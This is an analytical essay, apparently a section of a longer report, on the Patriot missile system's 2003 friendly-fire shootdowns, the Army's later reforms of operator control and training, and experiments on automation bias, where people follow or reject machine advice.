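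Interference is the best available explanation for the false track, but it is unproven. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the track to interference, and Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, suggested the same cause to MIT Technology Review. Postol also said that two of the interceptors fired at friendly aircraft had changed course considerably to reach them, which he considered a homing fault. Hawley gives a simpler explanation for why the interceptor hit the F/A-18. It was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The seeker had no missile to detect, so it locked on to the aircraft instead. The interceptor would have had to change course considerably if the false track was some distance from the aircraft.

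CNA and Central Command, however, say Patriot misclassified the aircraft itself. The battalion's data recorders were not working, according to Riggs, so the matter may never be settled.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias, and the timing supports him. Navy officials told White's father that his son had seen the two launches and tried to evade, but that the interceptors destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have needed to realise that the system had fired, work out that the missile was not real, and order the abort. Central Command eventually decided not to discipline anyone.

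#### Two occasions when crews held their fire

According to Riggs's sources, the other F/A-18 also changed on the screen that night from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile. Alpha battery, about 100 miles further south, received orders to launch. Its officers had more time than Echo's because they were further back. They used it to examine the flight data, the only information that could distinguish an aircraft from a missile, and did not fire.

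The next day, Echo's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire on its own, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed these tracks were friendly aircraft too.

Both units were right to override the system, but Alpha had better grounds. Its officers checked the track, whereas Echo's seem to have rejected everything on the screen. Echo had some reason for doubt, because an army that fired so few missiles in the whole war was unlikely to fire fifteen in one salvo. But if one of the fifteen had been real, distrusting the whole display would not have helped the soldiers find it.

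### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied the three incidents. It often found too little data to determine exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls, only one of which concerned Patriot alone.

The task force found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". It noted that the same problem had occurred in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The finding fits the Tornado, although the British board found the fault in the aircraft and not in Patriot's interrogator. It fits the F/A-18 less well, because a ballistic missile has no transponder and a crew learns nothing new when a track that already looks like a missile doesn't reply. If the track was a ghost, even perfect IFF equipment on the aircraft might not have removed it from the screen.

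The task force also found that the links and track-matching software needed to connect Patriot with the E-3s and the Navy's Aegis ships were "simply not there", although people tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged data and matched tracks. A battery could be "very much alone". The Tornado battery lacked the equipment to receive a wider air picture. In the F/A-18's case, the correct identification was available on data links, but nobody connected it with Patriot's track. CNA lists other, earlier points at which people could have intervened. For example, planners could have set up corridors for returning aircraft, and the operators could have told higher headquarters, which might have known more, that they were about to engage.

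The remaining shortfall was that Patriot's procedures, displays and software did not suit the war. The system was largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. The task force thought this design was necessary against heavy missile attacks, but crews in Iraq mostly had friendly aircraft overhead. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Two wrong engagements out of eleven

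In the 30 days of major combat, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft), and Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile engaged, which the task force rounded to 4,000 to 1.

Patriot shot down two of those flights, or one in 20,500, which is a very low error rate by most standards. But it engaged only eleven targets, nine missiles and two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. Ding puts the figure at three out of twelve because he includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

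Both figures are correct, but they measure different risks. The chance that Patriot will shoot down a given flight matters to a pilot about to take off. A crew about to fire needs to know how likely the target is to be friendly, which by Bayes' rule depends heavily on how rare real missiles are.

The table shows how the share changes with the error rate and the number of enemy missiles. It assumes 41,000 friendly sorties and that Patriot engages every enemy missile.

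| Friendly aircraft shot down | Number lost | Share of engagements that are wrong, with 9 enemy missiles | With 90 enemy missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sortie in 205,000 | 0.2 on average | 2% | 0.2% |
| **1 sortie in 20,500 (the 2003 rate)** | 2 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 sortie in 2,050 | 20 | 69% | 18% |

At ten times the error rate, Patriot would have shot down 20 friendly aircraft and most of its engagements would have been mistakes, even though 99.95% of flights would still have been safe from it. With nine enemy missiles, an engagement is more likely to be right than wrong only if Patriot shoots down fewer than one friendly sortie in about 4,600. With 90 missiles, the actual error rate of 2003 would have made only one engagement in 46 wrong. The task force's complaint that Patriot was a poor match for Iraq makes sense, because the same equipment would have had a much better record in the kind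 of war it was designed for.

The rate of one in 20,500 sorties is very uncertain because it is based on only two events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,700.

The number of sorties is also only a rough measure of how often Patriot could have made a mistake. Nobody has published how many of the 41,000 flights came within range of a Patriot radar. If only a tenth did, the rate was one in 2,050 of the flights that Patriot observed. But several batteries could track the same flight, and each could have misclassified it. The task force wrote that the possible observations of friendly aircraft were "in the millions". It may have multiplied 41,000 sorties by 60 batteries, which gives 2.5 million, although no battery could have observed every flight. Patriot's errors could therefore have been extremely rare per observation. Two of its eleven engagements were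 still wrong, but these uncertainties make it risky to use the 2003 rate to predict losses in another war.

The rate also does not measure how often the computer was wrong, because people stopped many of its errors from becoming shootdowns. Riggs reported that hundreds of false missile tracks had appeared. Before the invasion, he was in the battalion's operations centre when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. If even 100 of the false tracks appeared during the fighting, they outnumbered the real missiles by about eleven to one. A missile symbol would then usually have been false, and a crew would have needed further evidence before believing it. Echo's soldiers thought they had such evidence on 2 April, because this track looked more convincing than the false ones they knew.

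### The nine missiles

Despite these errors, Patriot engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was deployed to defend. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the interceptions as successes, based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles killed anyone in the coalition or did any damage. The board called this "a substantial success".

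Patriot's history is a reason for caution about such claims. In 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that it had shot down 41 of 42 Iraqi Scud missiles in the Gulf War, but congressional investigators concluded the next year that it had shot down no more than four out of 47. The 2003 figures are more credible because they rest on observations by other sensors, though the full report is classified. The Iraqi missiles of 2003 were easier targets than the Scuds in that they were fairly slow and did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the coalition's aim of destroying them at high altitude in case they carried chemical weapons.

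Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives. Nobody can verify that estimate, because it depends on where the missiles would have landed and what they carried. But even one missile hitting a crowded camp could have killed far more people than the two shootdowns did. On the first day of the war, according to Riggs, Army commanders credited Patriot with protecting 4,000 soldiers at a single site. A rule that prevented both shootdowns by letting several real missiles through could easily have led to more deaths than it prevented.

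Spring worried that the Pentagon's reaction to the accidents would slow future operations. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought that operators could have more say in firing without much delay. Alpha battery's decision to check the flight data is some evidence for Coyle's view, but its officers had longer to decide than Echo's. When a battery itself seems to be the target, a check has to take only seconds, and the system has to wait for the result before it fires.

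## Why Patriot crews trusted the system, and what the Army changed

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the US Army's chief of air defence artillery, asked the Army Research Laboratory how his branch had reached a point where the Patriot shootdowns were almost inevitable. He described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and thought they had shown an "absolute trust in automation".

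The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. John Hawley, the psychologist who led it, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. His team spent the summer and autumn reading the documents of the military boards of inquiry, interviewing people at the Army's air-defence base in Texas and watching crews train. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before the war. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for making sure that soldiers can operate the equipment it buys.)

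### From design to culture

Hawley called the first cause "undisciplined automation". Engineers automated Patriot's functions and expected the operators to handle whatever the system could not. Designers and testers gave little thought to what those remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the machine and its crew would be together.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic in Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at risk there, and in a nuclear war commanders would have tolerated mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for missiles. Hawley's early studies suggested that the logic was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it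 could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

The Army assumed that operators would make up for the computer's errors, but nobody had tested whether they could or told them about the misclassifications found in testing.

The 1991 Gulf War increased crews' trust in Patriot. Ballistic missiles were too fast for people to handle each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was delighted with the results, which congressional investigators later found to be poor. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came away with a culture of "trusting the system without question", and crews still believed that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

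Training did little to correct this belief. Crews learned to fight an air battle much as they learned to set up the equipment, by repeating a routine. Hawley and colleagues found that soldiers were taught the facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but got little practice in judging what to do. Evaluators tested the routines too, so crews who performed them well thought they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

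The Army also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts in the batteries' control stations and at battalion headquarters. After 1991 it had reduced the crews' experience and training. Operators who supervise a complex machine need to understand it well enough to tell when it is wrong, but Patriot's developers had expected automation to reduce the need for training.

Hawley therefore placed little blame on the crews, who had done what the Army trained them to do. The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both support his account of the training. Hawley was not a neutral observer, though, because he had warned about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper. One of the Army's investigators later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Several of his quotations also come from classified reports, so outsiders cannot check their context.

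Vane's phrase "almost inevitable" is probably too strong. Alpha battery's officers presumably had training similar to Echo's, yet they held their fire when they had time to check. The causes Hawley identified made a mistaken shot more likely, but the time a crew had to check also mattered.

### What an operator needs to use a veto

For about 20 years, American rules had required "positive human control" of automated missile defences without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials were satisfied if there was "a warm body" at the control station.

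To stop a mistaken shot, an operator must notice the track in time, work out that the computer is wrong and then stop the engagement. If a crew has an 80% chance of completing each step after managing the one before, it will stop only about half of the mistaken shots (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). The 80% figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows how a fairly capable crew could still be a weak safeguard.

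The error is hard to notice partly because the machine is usually right. An operator who has watched it work correctly for months has little reason to suspect the next track, and may never have seen it make a mistake. An instructor can simulate a mistake only if they know how the system fails.

To recognise an error, an operator needs a mental model, an understanding of how the system turns inputs into outputs. Hawley and colleagues argue that people struggle to form one if their job consists of unrelated tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. Earlier operators had learned by doing the work themselves. In 1987 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that automated systems might be "riding on the skills" of these former manual operators, and that their successors would not have those skills.

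Crews also had to decide quickly. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Hawley put the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two estimates may start from different moments. On either figure, a crew that first had to work out what was going on had little time left to question the computer. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the crew's formal authority.

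Better training may not be enough. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which experts could follow a situation with less constant attention than novices and catch up faster after an interruption. But by 2017 Hawley was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for this job, and he thought it might be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

### The reforms

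The main recommendations of Hawley's team in October 2004 were that the Army redesign Patriot's control arrangements so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more human control, and asked for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Crews get no practice in deciding whether a track is a missile if every target in the exercise is one.

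The quickest change had come during the war. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, began requiring them to get specific permission for each engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this had effectively taken Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at targets Patriot was defending, so the restriction was never tested. In 2017 the Air Force still held authority over Patriot's shots.

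The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which prevents Patriot from engaging a track until an operator explicitly consents (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It replaced the improvised practice of keeping launchers on standby, under which an order to ready the launchers had turned out to be an order to fire. Weapon Safe should prevent that misunderstanding, but it would not help a crew that consented because it believed a false symbol.

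The Army also tested a new command post for Patriot battalions, the Fire Coordination Center, which would take over the decision to fire from the soldiers in the control stations. It was modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser and was meant to give commanders a better picture of the airspace. USS Vincennes had such a centre, and its crew still passed a false report to the captain. Hawley wanted evidence that the new post would improve decisions and could make them fast enough.

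Instructors also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught soldiers to query the system for evidence for or against its classification, as Alpha battery's officers had done. Hawley's team and the Army's Air Defense School ran a demonstration in which experts trained soldiers from an operational Patriot unit using "deliberate practice", where a coach gives trainees feedback and helps them work on their weaknesses. The results were positive, and Patriot units can now get the extra training equipment. But according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army did little to reorganise its training around the method, which the team considered the most important part.

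### How far the reforms lasted

In 2006 the Army tested a software upgrade meant to fix many of the problems seen in Iraq. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that led to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test, according to Hawley. The test unit had completed its training events, but its crews had not reached the required standard. Testers often rewrote the scenarios to work around this. The Army mostly ignored these problems in its request to release the software.

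Hawley's explanation is that the Army had a working procedure for correcting faulty equipment but not faulty training. If a test showed a hardware fault, the programme manager had to produce a repair plan, which an independent evaluator monitored. If a test showed that soldiers could not operate the system properly, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible for training but could not require them to act. Officials therefore often described problems as training issues for someone to fix later, and most were never fixed.

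By 2017, Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. He was much less satisfied with the crews' expertise. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient, which research suggests takes several years. Incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

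The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, reached similar conclusions about training. For fiscal 2014, it reported that training was inadequate for complex engagements and that there was no money to improve it. Managers had accepted the risk this posed to the coming operational test. When the Army held that test in 2017, Patriot hit all five of its targets, but DOT&E again found the training inadequate, as it had been in three earlier tests. The following year, DOT&E reported that the problem continued and that there were new difficulties in how the system worked with its operators.

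The five hits are good evidence that Patriot could destroy a missile, but much weaker evidence about whether its crews would spare a friendly aircraft. DOT&E wanted future flight tests to include unannounced launches and crews whose skills were typical of ordinary units. It was also still asking for a flight test against an anti-radiation missile, 14 years after a Patriot had misidentified a Tornado as one.

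The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) states that the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past fratricides, though the system still has it. An operator now has to approve every shot, which is roughly the guidance the Army gave when Patriot was new.

Requiring explicit consent might well have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, but it does not address the Tornado shootdown, because a person approved that shot. An operator in semi-automatic mode still sees the computer's classification and needs the time and knowledge to question it.

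### Attacks that leave no time to check

Human checks also add risk, because a real missile keeps coming while the crew makes them. Hawley himself accepted that a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires too many missiles at once for people to handle individually. In such an attack, trusting the system too little could be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

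If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes and an operator needs 15 seconds to check each one, the operator can check only eight. The crew must either fire at the other 12 without checking them or let them through. The checks would also find few mistakes, since almost every missile on the screen in such an attack is real.

Patriot crews defended Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, when Iran fired missiles at it in June 2025. General Dan Caine, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it probably the largest single Patriot engagement in American history. According to Fox News' *Joint Chiefs chair Dan Caine spotlights 44 heroes who defended US base*, the Army had left 44 soldiers, aged 21 to 28, with two Patriot systems. Caine described a lieutenant of 25 or 26 in control of the missiles. In TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*, he says the lieutenant would have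 about two minutes to act.

The attack shows that the time pressure is real, and that the Army still gives young officers a great deal of responsibility. It is weaker evidence that Patriot needs automatic mode. It is unclear from Caine's account which mode the crews at Al Udeid used. If the Army had already stopped using automatic mode, they approved their shots and still fought a large battle. They were expecting an attack that evening, so they had good reason to believe the missiles on their screens were real. A crew not expecting an attack, with friendly aircraft overhead, has to make a harder decision in the same time.

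### Matching the mode to the situation

Hawley and colleagues discuss "adaptive automation", in which the operator can change how much the machine does as conditions change. They cite an experiment in which it outperformed a fixed division of labour, and describe Patriot's two modes as a limited version of adaptive automation. Under this approach, Patriot would need human approval to fire when missiles are rare and friendly aircraft are common, but could fire automatically during a heavy missile attack.

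In 2003 the batteries already had a setting that limited automatic fire to ballistic missiles. It did not protect the F/A-18, because the computer decided which tracks were ballistic missiles. A safer arrangement would rely on information independent of Patriot's own classification. For example, commanders could allow automatic fire only after satellites had detected launches and friendly aircraft had left the area.

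Even then, someone has to change the setting in time, and everyone has to keep track of which mode is in use, which the officer who ordered the launchers to ready on 2 April failed to do. Operators also need more training to be good at both modes, and they lose practice in one while they use the other.

Attacks that mix missiles and aircraft are harder still, because neither mode suits everything on the screen. The Defense Science Board expected Patriot to face such attacks in future wars. Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode was that it was nearly all-or-nothing, with few ways for an operator to influence the system's decisions. A more flexible design might fire automatically at missiles from one direction and require approval everywhere else. But crews would still have to judge where the computer could be trusted to fire on its own. Hawley thought they could learn this only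 through experience and practice on difficult cases, which is where the Army's reforms had made the least progress.

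## Experiments on when people follow or reject machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad machine advice and how often they reject good advice, because experimenters know the right answer to each task and can choose when the machine will be wrong. The shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 cannot be used to estimate these rates, because investigators mostly study decisions that ended badly.

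### The Navy's research after the Vincennes

After USS Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Its researchers also considered the opposite mistake, which the captain of USS Stark had made in 1987 when he did not fire on the Iraqi aircraft that attacked his ship. A display that only made crews more cautious could have led them to repeat it.

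*Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes how researchers first tested experienced officers with the Navy's existing displays. Six pairs of officers played a ship's captain and tactical action officer in a simulated Aegis combat information centre, and other Navy personnel played the rest of the team. Each pair went through four scenarios of about 25 minutes, each with 11 to 14 aircraft or ships of interest.

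The researchers counted errors that could lead to deaths or serious political embarrassment. They found an average of 14, ranging from 9 to 22, and the officers took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. Most errors were failures to act, such as not warning an approaching aircraft or not defending the ship once the aircraft was close enough to fire. The researchers recorded only two cases of wrongly opening fire, which they counted as errors because the officers had skipped required steps, not necessarily because they had chosen the wrong target.

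In *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report that officers mixed up similar track numbers and sometimes remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. The crew of the Vincennes may have made both mistakes. These mistakes were easy to make with the existing displays, because officers had to compare altitude readings from memory, often while checking three or four aircraft within a minute.

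The team's prototype display graphed each aircraft's past altitude and distance for the officer, and an arrow showed whether the aircraft was climbing, level or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the system's assessment of the aircraft, the assumptions behind that assessment, and any missing information. The designers deliberately left the decisions to the officers.

Eight experienced command teams each played two scenarios with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified significantly more of the critical aircraft and ships in the early and middle parts of a scenario, and were more likely to defend the ship in time. They also needed fewer messages to clarify an aircraft's speed or altitude.

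These results are good evidence that the display helped officers follow what was happening, but weaker evidence that it would prevent a wrongful shootdown, because the researchers measured awareness, communication and timely action, not how often the teams attacked harmless aircraft. The researchers also could not separate the effect of any one panel from the rest.

The programme also worked on training. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe an interactive trainer that taught officers facts and procedures at their own pace. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, sets out plans for research on combining training with the display. A better display alone would not help an officer who, like the captain's adviser on the Vincennes, did not look at it.

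### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what people do when a machine gives them bad advice, which the Navy's studies did not measure. Later military studies adopted their distinction between errors of commission (following wrong advice) and errors of omission (missing what the machine did not report).

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight with people who had none. According to Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point.

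Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, while those without it missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. One student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them.

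Students with the aid did better overall than those without it, although they did worse when the aid failed. The published article's abstract stresses the unaided students' better performance.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **88 events on which the aid was right** | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| **6 events the aid did not announce** | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| **6 events on which the aid was wrong** | 2.1 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
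| **All 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 51 points on average when it failed. If students had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have given more correct responses without it once it failed on more than about 20% of events. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in air defence, one wrongful shootdown may matter far more than several slow responses.

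On average, the students thought the aid gave the right instruction 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so an inflated view of the aid does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors.

Some of the apparent bias may also have been a sensible use of limited attention. The aid announced 94% of events, so its silence was evidence that nothing needed doing, and every glance at the gauges took attention from the joystick. Alberdi (2009) argues that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why these errors happen, and that training does not address every cause. Following the aid's wrong instructions is harder to excuse, because a glance at the relevant gauge or the map would have shown that they were wrong.

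Professional pilots made the same kind of error. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes a simulated flight in which the aircraft's alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

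### Training, reminders and a second person

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Some worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. Each student also received one of three kinds of training.

| Training | Share of wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Students could check the aid against the gauges and map | 64% |
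| Students must check the aid | 55% |
| Students must check the aid, and learned about errors of commission and omission | 43% |

Only the training about the errors themselves made a statistically significant difference, and students who received it still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions. Neither the reminders nor a second person had a detectable effect. None of the measures tested reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

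The result for pairs suggests that simply adding another person is not enough, but it does not show that the check Admiral Crowe recommended after the Vincennes incident would fail. Crowe wanted a second, senior officer to confirm a specific important report at a critical moment, which is a much clearer job than general monitoring. The co-pilots in the experiment had to do multiplication problems while they monitored the flight, and only the pilots pressed the buttons.

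The benefit from training partly supports the Army's decision to teach Patriot crews about incidents like those of 2003. Showing soldiers how the computer fails and how people come to follow it may help more than a general order to check it. But Skitka tested the students soon after their training, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit would last.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

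In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. The participants learned which features distinguished the two, then practised on five images with no time limit and immediate feedback.

Participants then identified ten more aircraft, with 10 seconds for each of the five easier images and 7 for each of the five harder ones. After most answers, they received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

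People's background in AI affected how often they changed their answers after receiving AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined factual knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The probability of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate background, and fell to 16% for those at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

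The rise and fall are modest, and the fall depends on relatively few people, because three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index where the highest score was 0.86. The researchers did not assign backgrounds at random, so people who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways.

Changing an answer was also not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The results for people who had done badly during practice are more useful. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes that affected accuracy were corrections, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. This suggests that knowing more about AI helped people judge when to accept its advice, at least among those who were poor at the task.

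Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice image wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every image right. This was reasonable, since people who are bad at a task have more to gain from advice. But the average practice score was only 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing between friend and enemy, so most participants did not represent trained operators well. Trained operators can usually check at least some of what a machine tells them.

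### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77% of practice images right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also scored higher on knowledge of AI and experience with it.

The researchers measured automation bias and algorithm aversion using only the easier images, where people could check the AI's advice against the visible features.

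| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier rounds with AI advice** | 516 | 1,592 |
| **Followed wrong advice** | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| **Classed as rejecting correct advice** | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| **Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong** | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The two sets of percentages differ mainly because they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was equally likely to be correct or wrong, so people could follow wrong advice in only about half of those rounds. Using half of the rounds as the denominator gives about 8% for the cadets (20 divided by half of 516) and 18% for the civilians (143 divided by half of 1,592).

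The 8.3% and 18.2% come from a statistical model of the 870 rounds in which the advice was wrong. The model adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI, but simple division gives almost the same figures. These higher figures are the relevant ones for an officer who wants to know how likely a person is to accept a machine's mistake.

Even these figures may understate the danger, because the wrong advice sometimes matched a person's own wrong answer, leaving nothing to change. The cadets' lower error rate is more impressive because they were probably right at first more often than the civilians, so there were more cases in which wrong advice could mislead them.

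#### Did both groups reject good advice equally?

The 44.4% and 45.1% are also shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was wrong, so they do not show that both groups rejected correct advice almost half the time. If the advice was correct in about half of those rounds, the researchers classed roughly 90% of responses to correct advice as rejections.

This is probably because Kahn and colleagues counted every unchanged answer as a rejection of the advice, even when the answer already agreed with it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as averse to the algorithm. They acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but it also seems unable to distinguish either from agreement with the AI.

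The cadets and civilians could therefore have differed despite the similar percentages. The cadets' first answers were probably right more often, so more of their unchanged answers would have been agreement with the advice. When correct advice contradicted their first answers, the cadets may have rejected it less often than the civilians did. For the same reason, the experiment does not establish the researchers' claim that people were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. A fair comparison would count only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

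#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the cadets less prone to automation bias. But the cadets changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). The description made almost no difference for the civilians.

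But the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from other explanations. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after ChatGPT and similar systems had given many people direct experience of AI mistakes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's knowledge had not changed enough to matter, but they did not survey new civilians to check. The civilians came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from West Point, which selects its students, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

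Neither background in AI nor practice score had a detectable effect on following wrong advice in the statistical model. The cadets' advantage therefore probably did not come only from knowing more about AI or being better at the task, at least as the survey measured them. Randomly assigning some cadets to receive training and comparing them with the rest would test its effect more convincingly.

### Whether time pressure increases reliance

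The aircraft experiments cannot isolate the effect of time pressure. The harder rounds always came last, with less time to answer and images that hid more of the aircraft. People changed their answers slightly more often in these rounds, but any of the three differences could be the reason.

Studies of time pressure have had conflicting results. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite a 2008 study in which people relied on automation more when they had less time, and a 2022 study in which they relied on it less. In their own experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates at least two weeks later. Half of the images in each session had a time limit.

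The AI improved the experts' performance overall, but about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure led the experts to give the AI's estimates more weight and made their errors larger, but it did not make them switch from a correct estimate to a wrong one more often.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that average reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely). The paper seems to use the same experiment, since it analyses 560 estimates of tumour cells, exactly the number that 28 experts would produce from 20 images. Its result is therefore probably not independent confirmation.

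*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that people under time pressure accepted more bad advice from an AI, rejected more good advice, and were slightly less accurate. Having less time to tell good advice from bad explains both errors better than the paper's suggestion that stress led participants to rely on the AI more. More reliance alone would also have made them accept more good advice.

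Studies may disagree partly because a deadline forces people to skip a step, and which step they skip depends on the task. If reading the advice takes two seconds and judging the image takes eight, someone with five seconds can do little except follow the advice. If judging the image takes two seconds and the advice comes with a long explanation, the same person may ignore the advice.

When people see the advice may also matter. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) predicted that time pressure would increase over-reliance when people saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement, but not necessarily when they saw it afterwards. People who see the advice first still have to find time to form an independent view to compare it with.

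In both aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Patriot operators are at a disadvantage because the computer's classification is already on the screen when they start to assess a track. The cadets' low error rate may therefore understate how often they would make mistakes at a Patriot console, even with the same deadline.

### From a survey to a control station

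Nobody in the aircraft experiments was in danger, so it is unclear whether fear would make people follow a machine more or less. Horowitz and Kahn cite research suggesting that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise. But when a system warns of an incoming missile, doubting it can also seem dangerous. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, fired in self-defence.

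The participants also worked alone, without commanders or standing orders. Operators in a real unit may follow a machine because their training and rules require it, as happened with the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. They may also hear its output second-hand from a colleague, as Captain Rogers did. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing teams in a laboratory to see how much organisations contribute to these errors.

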